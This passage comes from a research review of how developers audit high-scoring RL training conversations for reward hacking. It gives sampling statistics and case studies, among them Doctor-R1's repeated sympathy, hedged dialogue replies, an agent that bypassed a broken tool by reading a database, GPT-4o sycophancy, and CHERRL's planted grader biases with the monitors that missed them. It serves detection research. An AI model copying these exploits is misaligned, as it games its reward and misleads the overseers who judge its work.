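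Pinterest's gains depend on a risk score built to predict violations. A grader's score predicts reward instead, so high-scoring conversations may not be the ones most often at fault. In the worked case, the fault rate is ten times as high in the tail as elsewhere, but the tail is small and contains only 200 of the estimated 2,180 faulty conversations. Concentrating the sample on high scores then helps auditors study the tail but makes their overall estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues made their risk score less informative, their estimates remained nearly unbiased, but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

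#### The precedent in financial auditing

Financial auditors have used a similar design for over sixty years. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, traces monetary-unit sampling to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who presented his results to statisticians in 1963. The auditor treats each recorded dollar as a unit, lays the accounts end to end and picks dollars at a fixed interval. With an interval of $1,000, an account recorded at $800 has an 80% chance of selection and a $100 account has a 10% chance. Accounts larger than the interval are always selected, and auditors examine them separately. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2025), a guide from the professional body for American accountants, still includes case studies of the method.

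Stringer's method tests for overstatement, as an audit of top-scoring conversations does. It assumes that no account is overstated by more than its recorded value. An account recorded at zero can't enter the sample, so auditors have to check such accounts by other means. Likewise, if the chance of selection is strictly proportional to the grader's score, the audit can't include good conversations that the grader scored at zero.

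The comparison is weaker for potential harm. A dollar of overstatement is worth the same in any account, but a conversation that scores 0.9 can't necessarily do nine times as much harm as one that scores 0.1. In GRPO training, a closer equivalent of recorded value is the margin by which a conversation's score exceeds its group's average. Auditors could draw conversations with probability proportional to that margin, leaving out those that scored below average. The unweighted share of faulty conversations in this sample would estimate the share of the total margin that went to faulty conversations. A developer may care more about this figure than about the number of faulty conversations.

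### Keeping one exploit from filling the sample

When training spreads a successful exploit, near-copies of it can make up most of the top-scoring conversations. Suppose 620 of the 1,000 top-scoring conversations use the same formula of sympathy, and the other 380 fall into 19 groups of 20. A random sample of 100 would contain about 62 conversations that use the formula, and reviewers would learn nothing new from most of them. There is also a 12% chance that the sample would include no conversations from a particular group of 20.

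With quotas, the auditors first group the conversations by topic or similar wording, then read a fixed number from each group. Reading five from each of 20 groups gives a sample of 100 that includes every group. If one small group consists of conversations in which the policy claims to have contacted a therapist, the auditors will read five of them.

Quotas distort the raw fault rate, sometimes making it too low. Suppose all five conversations from the large group are faulty, along with three from the small groups. The raw rate is 8%. But each conversation read from the large group stands for 124 conversations and each of the others for only 4, so the weighted estimate is $5 \times 124 + 3 \times 4 = 632$ faulty conversations, or 63% of the tail. This correction works only if the auditors chose at random within each group. If they picked the most typical or most striking examples, they don't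 know the inclusion probabilities and can't weight the results.

Grouping conversations helps auditors find a fault only when the fault is more common in some groups than in others. If the grader accepts an empty promise as a practical plan in 5% of conversations about each of grief, work and sleep, auditors who set quotas by topic won't find the fault any sooner than they would with a random draw. Kim cites a 2025 study by Unell and colleagues in which selecting items by cluster reduced the error in estimates of how well an AI judge agreed with humans, which is a different quantity from a fault rate.

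Repetition also limits how far the findings apply beyond the log. A random sample gives a valid estimate for the log it came from, even if the log is full of near-copies. But if auditors want to predict behaviour in new scenarios, 50 conversations on one scenario tell them less than 50 on different ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of the average of $n$ judgments from a single cluster:

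$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one judgment and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgments in the cluster. If $\rho$ is 0.1, 50 conversations from one cluster give about as much information as 8.5 independent ones, and adding more from that cluster can't raise this number above 10.

GRPO generates several conversations per scenario, so auditors will often see this kind of correlation. Ameur and colleagues simulated a comparison of eight equally good AI systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. A test that accounted for the repositories reduced this to 3.5%.

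### The odds of catching a fault

Many audits set out to discover exploits that nobody has thought of, and then the size of the sample matters more than the weighting. If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of the tail and reviewers recognise it with sensitivity $r$, the chance that $n$ random readings produce at least one finding is

$$1 - (1 - pr)^n$$

If reviewers read 50 conversations drawn at random from the top-scoring tail and recognize every fault, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one case of a fault that occurs in 5% of the tail, and about a 40% chance for a fault that occurs in 1%. If they catch only 60% of cases, their chance of finding the more common fault falls to 78%.

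| Share of the tail with the fault | Share of cases reviewers catch | Chance with 50 readings | Chance with 100 readings | Readings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 92% | 99% | 59 |
| 5% | 60% | 78% | 95% | 99 |
| 1% | 100% | 40% | 63% | 299 |
| 1% | 60% | 26% | 45% | 498 |

These figures assume that the tail is much larger than the sample. In a tail of 1,000, a sample of 299 covers about 30% of the conversations and does somewhat better than the formula predicts.

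The formula also assumes that reviewers miss cases independently of one another. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 60% might catch every clumsy exploit and miss every subtle one, in which case extra readings would never reveal the subtle ones. Estimating sensitivity, and correcting a fault rate for it, requires conversations whose faults are already known.

Reviewers may also fail to recognise a pattern from one case, since a single hollow promise could look like chance. If a fault occurs in 5% of the tail, reviewers who read 50 conversations from it and miss nothing have only a 46% chance of seeing three or more cases.

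A small random sample is likely to miss rare faults outside the tail. If the policy overlooks a hint of self-harm in 0.1% of the other 99,000 conversations, it does so about 99 times, but a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. Auditors worried about a particular rare fault do better to search for it directly, for instance among conversations that mention self-harm, and to report those results separately from the random sample.

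### When reviewers find nothing

Fifty readings without a fault don't show that the tail has none. If 6% of the tail were faulty, a random sample of 50 would still contain no faulty conversation about 4.5% of the time, since $0.94^{50} \approx 0.045$. By the usual standard, such a result isn't surprising enough to rule out a rate of 6%. The exact upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which the chance of finding nothing is 5%:

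$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 50 readings, the exact limit is 5.8%, and the approximation gives 6%. So in a tail of 1,000 conversations, nearly 60 could be faulty. If reviewers catch only 60% of faults, the limit rises to almost 10%.

The same result outside the tail allows for many more faulty conversations. If the experts in the worked case had found no faults in their 100 readings from the other 99,000 conversations, the upper limit on the fault rate there would have been about 3%, or some 2,900 conversations. The ordinary standard error would have wrongly implied that the estimate of zero faults was perfectly precise, because the sample variance is zero when every verdict is the same.

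Stringer developed his method partly because of this problem. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes a study of 55 sets of customer accounts in which the median error rate was 2.4%, so a sample of 100 accounts would typically contain only two or three errors. Those sets were chosen because they had many errors, and in ordinary audits a sample may well contain none. Stringer wanted a reasonable upper limit on the size of the error even then. Financial auditors usually need only that upper limit, and an audit of top-scoring conversations that finds no errors should report one too.

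After a clean first batch, auditors may be tempted to continue until they find a fault, or to stop as soon as the numbers look good. Reading about 300 conversations without finding a fault lowers the upper limit on the fault rate to 1%, but only if the auditors chose that number beforehand. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which somebody recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every item, up to 3,000 items. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals designed for constant checking, did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider at the end. Auditors who only want to prove that a fault exists can stop at the first clear case. Those who want to report a rate should fix the number of readings in advance or use a confidence sequence.

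## Case reports from developers who read their models' conversations

The closest published case to an audit of top-scoring conversations comes from the training of Doctor-R1, a medical model built at Tsinghua University. Lai and colleagues read consultations that the grader had scored highly, found an exploit and changed the reward. Their account, a few paragraphs in an appendix, shows that such reading can find a fault but not how reliably it does so. Other developers have published accounts of reading their models' output, but they relied less on reward to choose what to read, or didn't use it at all.

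### Doctor-R1 and the repeated sympathy

Doctor-R1 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 100,000 simulated consultations of up to ten turns on each side. Its grader also had 8 billion parameters and rated every turn on eight criteria. Throughout training, Lai and colleagues reviewed about 50 high-reward consultations a day by hand, looking for ones that were technically correct but subtly unhelpful. They also sampled some low-reward consultations to check that the grader stayed consistent.

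Early in training, the readers found that the model repeated sympathetic statements, which raised its Empathy score while giving the patient little information. This worked partly because the grader's instructions reserve the top empathy mark for simple, reassuring language that shows genuine compassion, and none of the eight criteria mentions repetition. The grader also scores each turn separately, so the same sympathetic sentence can earn credit each time.

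The team then revised the weights and the vetoes, which are penalties that override the weighted sum. In the published version, a turn with ratings $S_i$ between −5 and 5 receives

$$R_{\text{turn}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if safety} < 0 \\ -0.75 & \text{if reasoning or accuracy} < 0 \\ \dfrac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{5\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward gives safety, reasoning and medical accuracy a weight of 1.0 each, information gathering 0.8, completeness and faithfulness to a real doctor's reply 0.7 each, and empathy and humility 0.5 each, for a total of 6.2. Raising the empathy rating from 0 to 5 therefore adds only 0.08 to the reward, while the same improvement in reasoning adds 0.16.

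One of the paper's examples shows the effect. A woman with a suspected narrowing of the artery to her kidney refuses a scan for privacy reasons and asks what else she can do. The model's reply contains questions about her kidney function and symptoms but doesn't answer hers. The turn received an empathy rating of 2 and a reward of 0.719. Perfect empathy would have raised the reward only to 0.768. But 0.719 is already high for a turn that didn't address the patient's question, an omission noted in the grader's written critique. A clinician might well call the turn overrated because of that omission, regardless of its empathy.

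The vetoes are a less certain defence against hollow sympathy, because they apply only to negative ratings. Suppose a turn gets 5 for safety, empathy and humility and 0 for everything else. No veto applies, and the reward is 0.32. If the grader rates the turn's reasoning −1 instead of 0, the reward drops to −0.75. The result therefore depends on whether an 8-billion-parameter grader treats missing reasoning as bad reasoning. Even with a reward of 0.32, the turn is reinforced if the other attempts in the group do worse.

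#### Evidence that the repair worked

Lai and colleagues report that later reviews confirmed the repair, but they give no counts. They also trained one version without the vetoes. The share of test responses with a negative safety rating rose from 0.8% to 1.8%, or from about 4 to 9 of 500 responses. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, and the ratings came from the team's own grader. The average empathy score fell slightly without the vetoes, from 4.39 to 4.19 out of 5, whereas we might expect it to rise if the vetoes had been the main thing holding back excess sympathy.

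The finished model seems to do more than repeat sympathetic phrases. On MAQuE, an automated test of medical questioning, it scored 93.8 for empathy, compared with 43.2 for the base model and 75.2 for GPT-4.1. Its score for how much relevant ground its questions covered rose much less, from 33.5 to 38.5, and stayed below GPT-4.1's 46.0. But its diagnostic accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, which repeated sympathy could not have achieved. Five paid annotators without medical training also preferred its conversations to those of four other models, both for empathy and for coherence, which included avoiding needless repeated questions.

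The published comparisons don't isolate what the daily reading contributed, because they don't include a second training run with the original reward and no human review. Lai and colleagues also don't publish the original weights. One passage in the appendix still describes five dimensions instead of eight, which may be left over from an earlier version of the reward.

The team also doesn't say who read the consultations. It recruited two licensed physicians but mentions them only as evaluators of the results, so the daily reviewers may have been engineers. An engineer can spot repeated sympathy as easily as a doctor can, but is less likely to notice a missed drug interaction. The team doesn't report how many overrated consultations the reviewers found, whether two people ever read the same one, or how often they agreed.

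The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the reviewers read. At 448 consultations per training step and 67 minutes per step, one pass through the data would have taken about ten days, in which they would have read about 500 consultations. If they chose these at random from the high-reward consultations, they had a 99% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that persisted in 1% of that group. But the paper gives neither the cut-off for "high reward" nor the method of selection. If the reviewers just read the highest-scoring consultations each day, their findings apply only to the conversations they read.

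#### Checking the grader against physicians

Lai and colleagues also compared their grader with GPT-4.1 and the two physicians on 40 cases from the test set. This was a separate exercise from the daily reviews, and they did not choose the cases by reward. The average scores out of 5 were:

| Model | Physicians | Training grader | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 4.31 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
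| Doctor-R1 | 4.30 | 3.36 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4.05 | 3.38 | 3.25 |
| UltraMedical-8B | 3.47 | 3.06 | 2.33 |

They describe the ranking as highly consistent and state that all three judges placed Doctor-R1 first among the open-source models. The second claim doesn't match the table, where the physicians put Baichuan-M2 ahead by 0.01. That gap is too small to matter in practice, so the physicians had no clear favourite between the two. The bigger disagreement is over GPT-5, which the grader placed first and the physicians third. The two rankings agree only in placing Doctor-R1 second and UltraMedical last.

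For individual scores, the paper reports Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. It gives the correlation between the grader and the physicians only as "above 0.24". If the figure is close to 0.24 and comes from 40 independent pairs of scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.5, so the data would be compatible with no relationship. The grader agreed better with another language model, GPT-4.1 (correlation above 0.52), than with the physicians.

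A low correlation may partly reflect inconsistency between the physicians as well as errors by the grader. Still, it gives little reason to trust the grader at the top of its range. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.24 over all conversations falls to about 0.08 within the top 1%, where the grader's ranking would be almost useless for predicting which consultations a physician would prefer.

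The table offers some reassurance about reward hacking. If Doctor-R1 had learned mainly to exploit its grader, the grader should overrate it compared with models that never trained against that grader. Instead, the grader scored it 0.02 below GPT-5, while the physicians scored it 0.25 above. The physicians also gave it the highest marks of the four models for safety and information gathering, but they did not rate empathy, the dimension the model had exploited.

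### Exploits in simulated everyday dialogue

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* describes a wider range of exploits in a simpler task. A model with 3 billion parameters read the beginning of an everyday conversation and predicted what the next speaker would say. A judge built from the same model compared the prediction with the real reply. The judge awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one point for including all the information.

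Besides the long and excessively polite replies described earlier, the researchers found the model asking unnecessary clarifying questions, repeating recent turns word for word, and putting several alternative replies in parentheses. Such replies scored well because a reply that hedges between several answers is more likely to contain the right one, and a long reply is less likely to leave something out. Better filters stopped some of the simpler tricks.

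The training score rose to about 1.4 out of 2 for models that answered directly and about 1.8 for models that first wrote out their reasoning, even though both became worse at predicting the real replies. The log-probability they assigned to those replies fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 for the models that answered directly and −10.2 for those that reasoned first.

Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the replies real people had written, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate reply in each pair. The untrained model won 36.5% of its comparisons. Neither model trained against the judge won any. A model trained without the judge, to make the real replies more probable, won 49.75%, about even with real people.

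The researchers had checked their judges before training. On 50 samples rated by people, scores from the much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with the human ratings at only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, so the researchers dropped both criteria. The correlations for meaning and completeness exceeded 0.5. On those two criteria, the small judge's scores also correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5, so the researchers trained against the small judge.

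This chain of comparisons is weaker than it looks. If the small judge correlates with Claude at 0.5, and Claude with people at 0.5, the correlation between the small judge and people could be anything from −0.5 to 1. The samples also came from ordinary human dialogue and included no replies from a model rewarded over hundreds of training steps for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Even an excellent result on them could not have ruled out these exploits.

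*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* does not explain how the researchers chose the transcripts in which they noticed the exploits, so there is no evidence that they chose by reward. The selection method may have made little difference late in training, when most replies scored well. The task also made the faults unusually easy to see, since a person would obviously not answer a simple question with a monologue. A bad reply to someone in distress, by contrast, may sound natural.

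### Looking for high rewards with little work

The Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes a broader search for reward hacking, in a model that does office tasks with files and software instead of holding conversations. The search used reward as a signal, but reward did not determine the sample. Automatic detectors first screened the records for suspicious actions, such as tampering with the grader, and for unusually high rewards after very little work. Each record was then reviewed in the context of its task, and anything suspicious got a second, independent review. For the most serious cases, the team went back to the raw sequence of actions.

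In its latest audit of 4,352 records, the Accio Team confirmed four cases of reward hacking, or about 0.09%. All four came from repeated attempts at a single task, so they are effectively one fault, which the team blames more on the task's design than on the model. The count is conservative because the team confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. Hollow sympathy would rarely meet that standard because it involves no forbidden action.

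Comparing reward with effort may be useful for conversations too. A chatbot that gets a reward of 0.95 for five nearly identical replies deserves a closer look than one that gets the same reward for asking about the user's situation and helping to make a plan. Auditors could compute the ratio of reward to effort for every conversation in the log and use it to choose additional conversations to read. Nobody appears to have tested this on supportive conversations.

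The Accio Team also found that exploits can influence which tasks developers keep for training. Developers often keep tasks that the model solves at least once in several attempts. One task required a tool that did not work, so no honest attempt could succeed. An attempt that bypassed the tool and read the underlying database could still earn a reward, which made the task look solvable and worth keeping. Training on it would have taught the model to repeat the exploit. The team now applies the same checks when selecting tasks as during training, and uses each confirmed case to improve the detectors.

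### What testers noticed before the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows what can happen when experts do notice something wrong. The company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

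The reward was part of the cause. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from a few days earlier, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

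Before release, experienced model designers talked to the new version, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released it because of these results and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting the automated evaluations and the user trial over its testers.

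The user trial was a poor check for this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and on which of two replies users preferred, and the new reward signal came from the same kind of feedback. If people tend to reward agreement, both the training and the trial will favour an agreeable model. Of the checks described, only the testers' review depended on neither users' approval nor a fixed set of questions.

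Even so, one failure does not prove that testers' instincts are reliable. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it does not report how often testers had similar doubts about versions that caused no trouble. If testers find something slightly off in every update, their doubts about this one carried little information. A developer could check how reliable reviewers' instincts are by recording each reviewer's concerns before release.

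The testers held their own conversations with a finished candidate model, so they saw the replies their own questions provoked rather than a sample selected by reward. Reading the replies that scored highest on the thumbs-up signal might have helped them describe the problem more specifically, since agreeable ones were probably common among those replies. A list of 30 replies endorsing bad decisions would be harder to dismiss than a feeling that the tone has changed. But OpenAI has not described any such reading, so this is a guess.

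OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

### OpenAI's clinician review of sensitive conversations

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported on a much larger review by outside experts. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards support outside the chat, and says this reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. The experts came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025).

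The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The review compared finished models, so it can show that one responds better than another, but not whether the conversations that earned the most reward in training were good.

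OpenAI's automated tests showed larger improvements. The Decoder gives the share of responses that followed the company's guidelines, from which the fall in failures can be calculated:

| Topic | Before | After | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% | 94% |

The clinicians' and the automated grader's figures measure different changes, so they don't show that the grader was more generous. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that the 52% figure for suicide and self-harm compares the new model with GPT-4o, while the rise from 77% to 91% compares it with an earlier version of GPT-5. A direct test would need clinicians and the grader to score the same responses.

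The choice of test cases can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company built its new automated evaluations around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such a set includes some cases that an older model failed only by chance. A new model will do better on those even if it is no better overall, because they were not chosen based on its own failures.

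Difficult cases are still useful because conversations about these topics are rare. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that an estimated 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users have them. A random sample of 1,800 users would be expected to include only one to three of these users, so OpenAI used high-risk test prompts as well as real-world data.

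According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the same clinicians contributed guidance on how the model should behave. This makes them well qualified to apply the guidance, but less independent as judges of it. If they overlooked something in the guidance, they may overlook it again when they read the responses. An audit could avoid this by giving at least part of the sample to clinicians who did not help write the guidance.

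The Star reports that even with a shared standard, the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, a raw percentage that includes agreement by chance. So when a single clinician judges a conversation to be overrated, that may reflect the clinician's own view rather than a mistake by the grader.

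## Controlled experiments on graders with known flaws

The developers in the case reports couldn't know which exploits they had missed, but researchers who plant a flaw themselves know what an audit should find. In one such experiment at Anthropic, Claude's developer, four teams of people searched a model for a flaw they knew nothing about. In others, software did the searching and people only checked labels, or simulated users replaced people.

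### One planted bias at a time

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment from June 2026 in which the grader has one known bias. A language model scores each response against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second check looks for one planted feature, such as self-praise, and adds a bonus when it finds it:

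$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the total. The researchers log the two parts separately, so they can tell whether the reward is rising because the answers are better or because more of them have the feature. "Clean" only means free of the planted bias, since the underlying judge may have other biases.

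The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on VerInstruct, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and on HealthBench. For each set of tasks, they planted four biases in the grader, one per run, favouring particular words, a particular format, a warm closing tone or praise of the response itself. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the researchers suspect that the model produced the favoured feature too rarely to discover that it earned extra reward.

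On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8. Training with the clean grader raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. For the other two exploited biases, the run that rewarded particular words ended at 44.4 and the one that rewarded tone at 43.2. A developer who compared these two models only with the starting model would have seen an improvement and could easily have overlooked that most of the gain from clean training was missing.

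An automated benchmark can miss the damage too. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 after clean training. Yet on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers, it scored 10.5, higher than the cleanly trained model's 8.5. The CHERRL team suspects that the Arena-Hard judge prefers some of the same habits.

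### Counting the shortcut among the highest scores

CHERRL measures almost the same thing as an audit of top-scoring responses. At each training step, a program takes every response with a total reward of at least 0.99 and calculates the share that contain the planted shortcut. It skips steps with fewer than 20 such responses.

As the theory of selection predicts, the shortcut is more common in this group than elsewhere, because the bonus lowers the clean score a response needs to get in from 0.99 to 0.49. Suppose 5% of responses contain the shortcut and that, with or without it, 40% of responses have a clean score of at least 0.49 and 10% have one of at least 0.99. The high-scoring group then contains 11.5% of all responses: 2% with the shortcut (0.05 × 0.4) and 9.5% without it (0.95 × 0.1). The shortcut therefore appears in about 17% of the group, more than three times its overall rate.

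The researchers date the onset of reward hacking to the first step where this share and the average bonus over all responses each reach a threshold. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds, from 15% to 30% for the share and from 0.08 to 0.12 for the average bonus, and chose the step that came up most often. The six onsets ranged from step 68 to 478.

With a bonus of 0.5, an average of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16% to 24% of responses earn it. The shortcut is therefore already common at the onset, and attentive readers might notice it earlier. Even if only 15% of high-scoring responses contain the shortcut, a random sample of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one that does.

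The policy seems to have taken longer to exploit a shortcut that was rarer in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. The researchers compared the odds of finding each feature in the two groups during the first 60 steps. On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.02 for the warm tone, so it was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy was exploiting it by step 68. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.57, and exploitation began at step 460. Rewarding quality probably held self-praise back at first, because it was rarer in good answers. The pattern is tentative, since each task had only three exploited biases. If it holds more widely, the earliest exploits will often be habits that also appear in good conversations, such as expressions of sympathy.

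Once a shortcut took hold, it could spread quickly. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the shortcut's share passed 20% at step 93 and 60% at step 111. Audits at steps 80 and 120 would have missed the whole rise. The format shortcut on VerInstruct spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. It was also harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

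To check that people can see these shortcuts, five of the paper's authors labelled 120 responses from four runs, drawn equally from before, around and after the onset. They marked the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant, without seeing the training step, the score or one another's labels. All five agreed on 85 responses, and in 34 of the other 35 the labels differed by only one level. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.897. But the authors had a definition of the shortcut in front of them and had practised on examples, so the result shows that people can consistently recognise a shortcut that somebody has already described, which is much easier than noticing an unknown one.

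### Searching across checkpoints

An auditor of a real training run has no such description. CHERRL's detection agent, built for this situation, is a language model that searches the training logs with software tools. It can read the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards at each step, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs at different steps and narrows down when it became common.

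The researchers compared the agent with a simpler monitor that read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step on its own. In the table, the range in brackets shows how far the onset moves when the thresholds change.

| Task and planted bias | Onset | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alarm |
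| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alarm |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent's estimates were within the range in four runs and at most six steps outside it in the other two. The simple monitor missed three runs, and missed the same three when the researchers also gave it the scores. A friendly closing line looks like ordinary politeness in a single response, but it is suspicious when nearly every late response has one and few early responses do. A person who reads 48 conversations one at a time, without comparing checkpoints, could easily miss this pattern too.

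The agent was less reliable at naming the shortcut. It described the warm tone as padding with commentary, and a version built on another model classified self-praise on HealthBench as a format template. Developers who relied on these labels could fix the wrong part of the grader. All six test runs contained reward hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would report it in a run that had none.

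#### Advice for human auditors

Drawing on the agent's search records, the CHERRL team advises human auditors not to read only the latest high-scoring outputs. The team recommends identifying a possible shortcut, measuring how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints, and reading more closely where it starts to rise. A convincing report needs to show that the shortcut was rare or absent at first, then rose sharply, and still earned high rewards afterward.

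An early version of the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct run that rewarded particular words. It correctly recognised reward hacking, but dated the onset to step 631, the final checkpoint, instead of step 116. Another version searched the steps in between and dated it to step 115.

Human reviewers could narrow down the onset in the same way. Suppose a training run has 600 steps, and reviewers read 20 random conversations from the top 1% at step 0 and every 100 steps after that, 140 in all. They find hollow comfort in none of the conversations up to step 200, in 5 of 20 at step 300 and in 14 of 20 at step 400. They then read 20 more at each of steps 225, 250 and 275. From these 200 readings, they get a good idea of when the fault spread. Reading 20 conversations at every 25th step would have taken 500 readings. Once the developers have repaired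 the grader, they can resume training from an earlier checkpoint.

The date is still approximate. If 10% of the conversations at a checkpoint have the fault, a sample of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers should also receive the conversations from each batch in random order without step numbers, as the five CHERRL authors did. Otherwise they may look harder for faults in later ones.

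This kind of search works best on shortcuts that leave visible traces, as most of CHERRL's do. A program can count a stock phrase or a format at every step more easily than it can count conversations that sound caring for eight turns and never get to the user's problem. CHERRL acknowledges that its method may not carry over to subtler exploits, which may require human auditors or a stronger independent evaluation. Its policy also wrote single responses instead of whole conversations. Its agent only detects reward hacking, and CHERRL leaves correcting rewards automatically to future work.

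### Looking for exploits before the policy finds them

Auditors who read training logs can find only exploits that the policy has already produced. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed ReQueST, a method for finding errors in a learned reward model before any policy could exploit them. It generates hypothetical behaviour that the reward model would score highly, and a person judges that behaviour. If the person dislikes it, they have found an error. The reward model is then retrained on the person's judgements.

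ReQueST chooses a sequence of actions $\tau$ by solving

$$\tau^\ast = \arg\max_\tau \left[\,J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)\,\right]$$

where $J(\tau)$ is the predicted reward and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the sequence under a model of the environment. A larger $\lambda$ makes the behaviour more realistic but leaves less freedom to search for errors.

One experiment used a simple navigation task with a goal and a trap. From a few demonstrations, the reward model had learned that moving up and to the right was good, even beyond the goal. The first queries, chosen to maximise predicted reward, were therefore in the top right corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the reward model before an agent could exploit the error.

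Queries that maximise predicted reward can reveal errors in a reward model, but in the same experiment they were not needed to correct it on the navigation task. ReQueST also generated queries to maximise the model's uncertainty, to minimise predicted reward and to maximise novelty. Reddy and colleagues found that leaving out only the reward-maximising queries did not hurt performance, but leaving out the uncertainty-maximising ones did.

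In a more complex task, a car-racing game, unrestricted optimization produced sequences that a person could not have understood, and ReQueST worked best there when restricted to physically possible behaviour. Auditors who search for text that maximises a grader's score may likewise end up with gibberish, and a clinician's rating of gibberish reveals little about conversations the policy might produce. Reddy and colleagues simulated all their users, so their experiments didn't test whether real people can judge such sequences.

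### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

A grader can have many loopholes that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one it will exploit from how often the policy produces a pattern before training and how often the grader wrongly accepts it. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, a pattern's exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

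where $p$ is the share of responses that show the pattern and $a$ is the share of those that the grader wrongly accepts. Exposure is the number of times per step that the pattern can be expected to earn an undeserved reward.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the grader half the time has an exposure of 5.1. A pattern that fools the grader 90% of the time but appears in only 1% of responses has an exposure of 2.3. The policy should exploit the more common pattern first, even though the other is better at fooling the grader.

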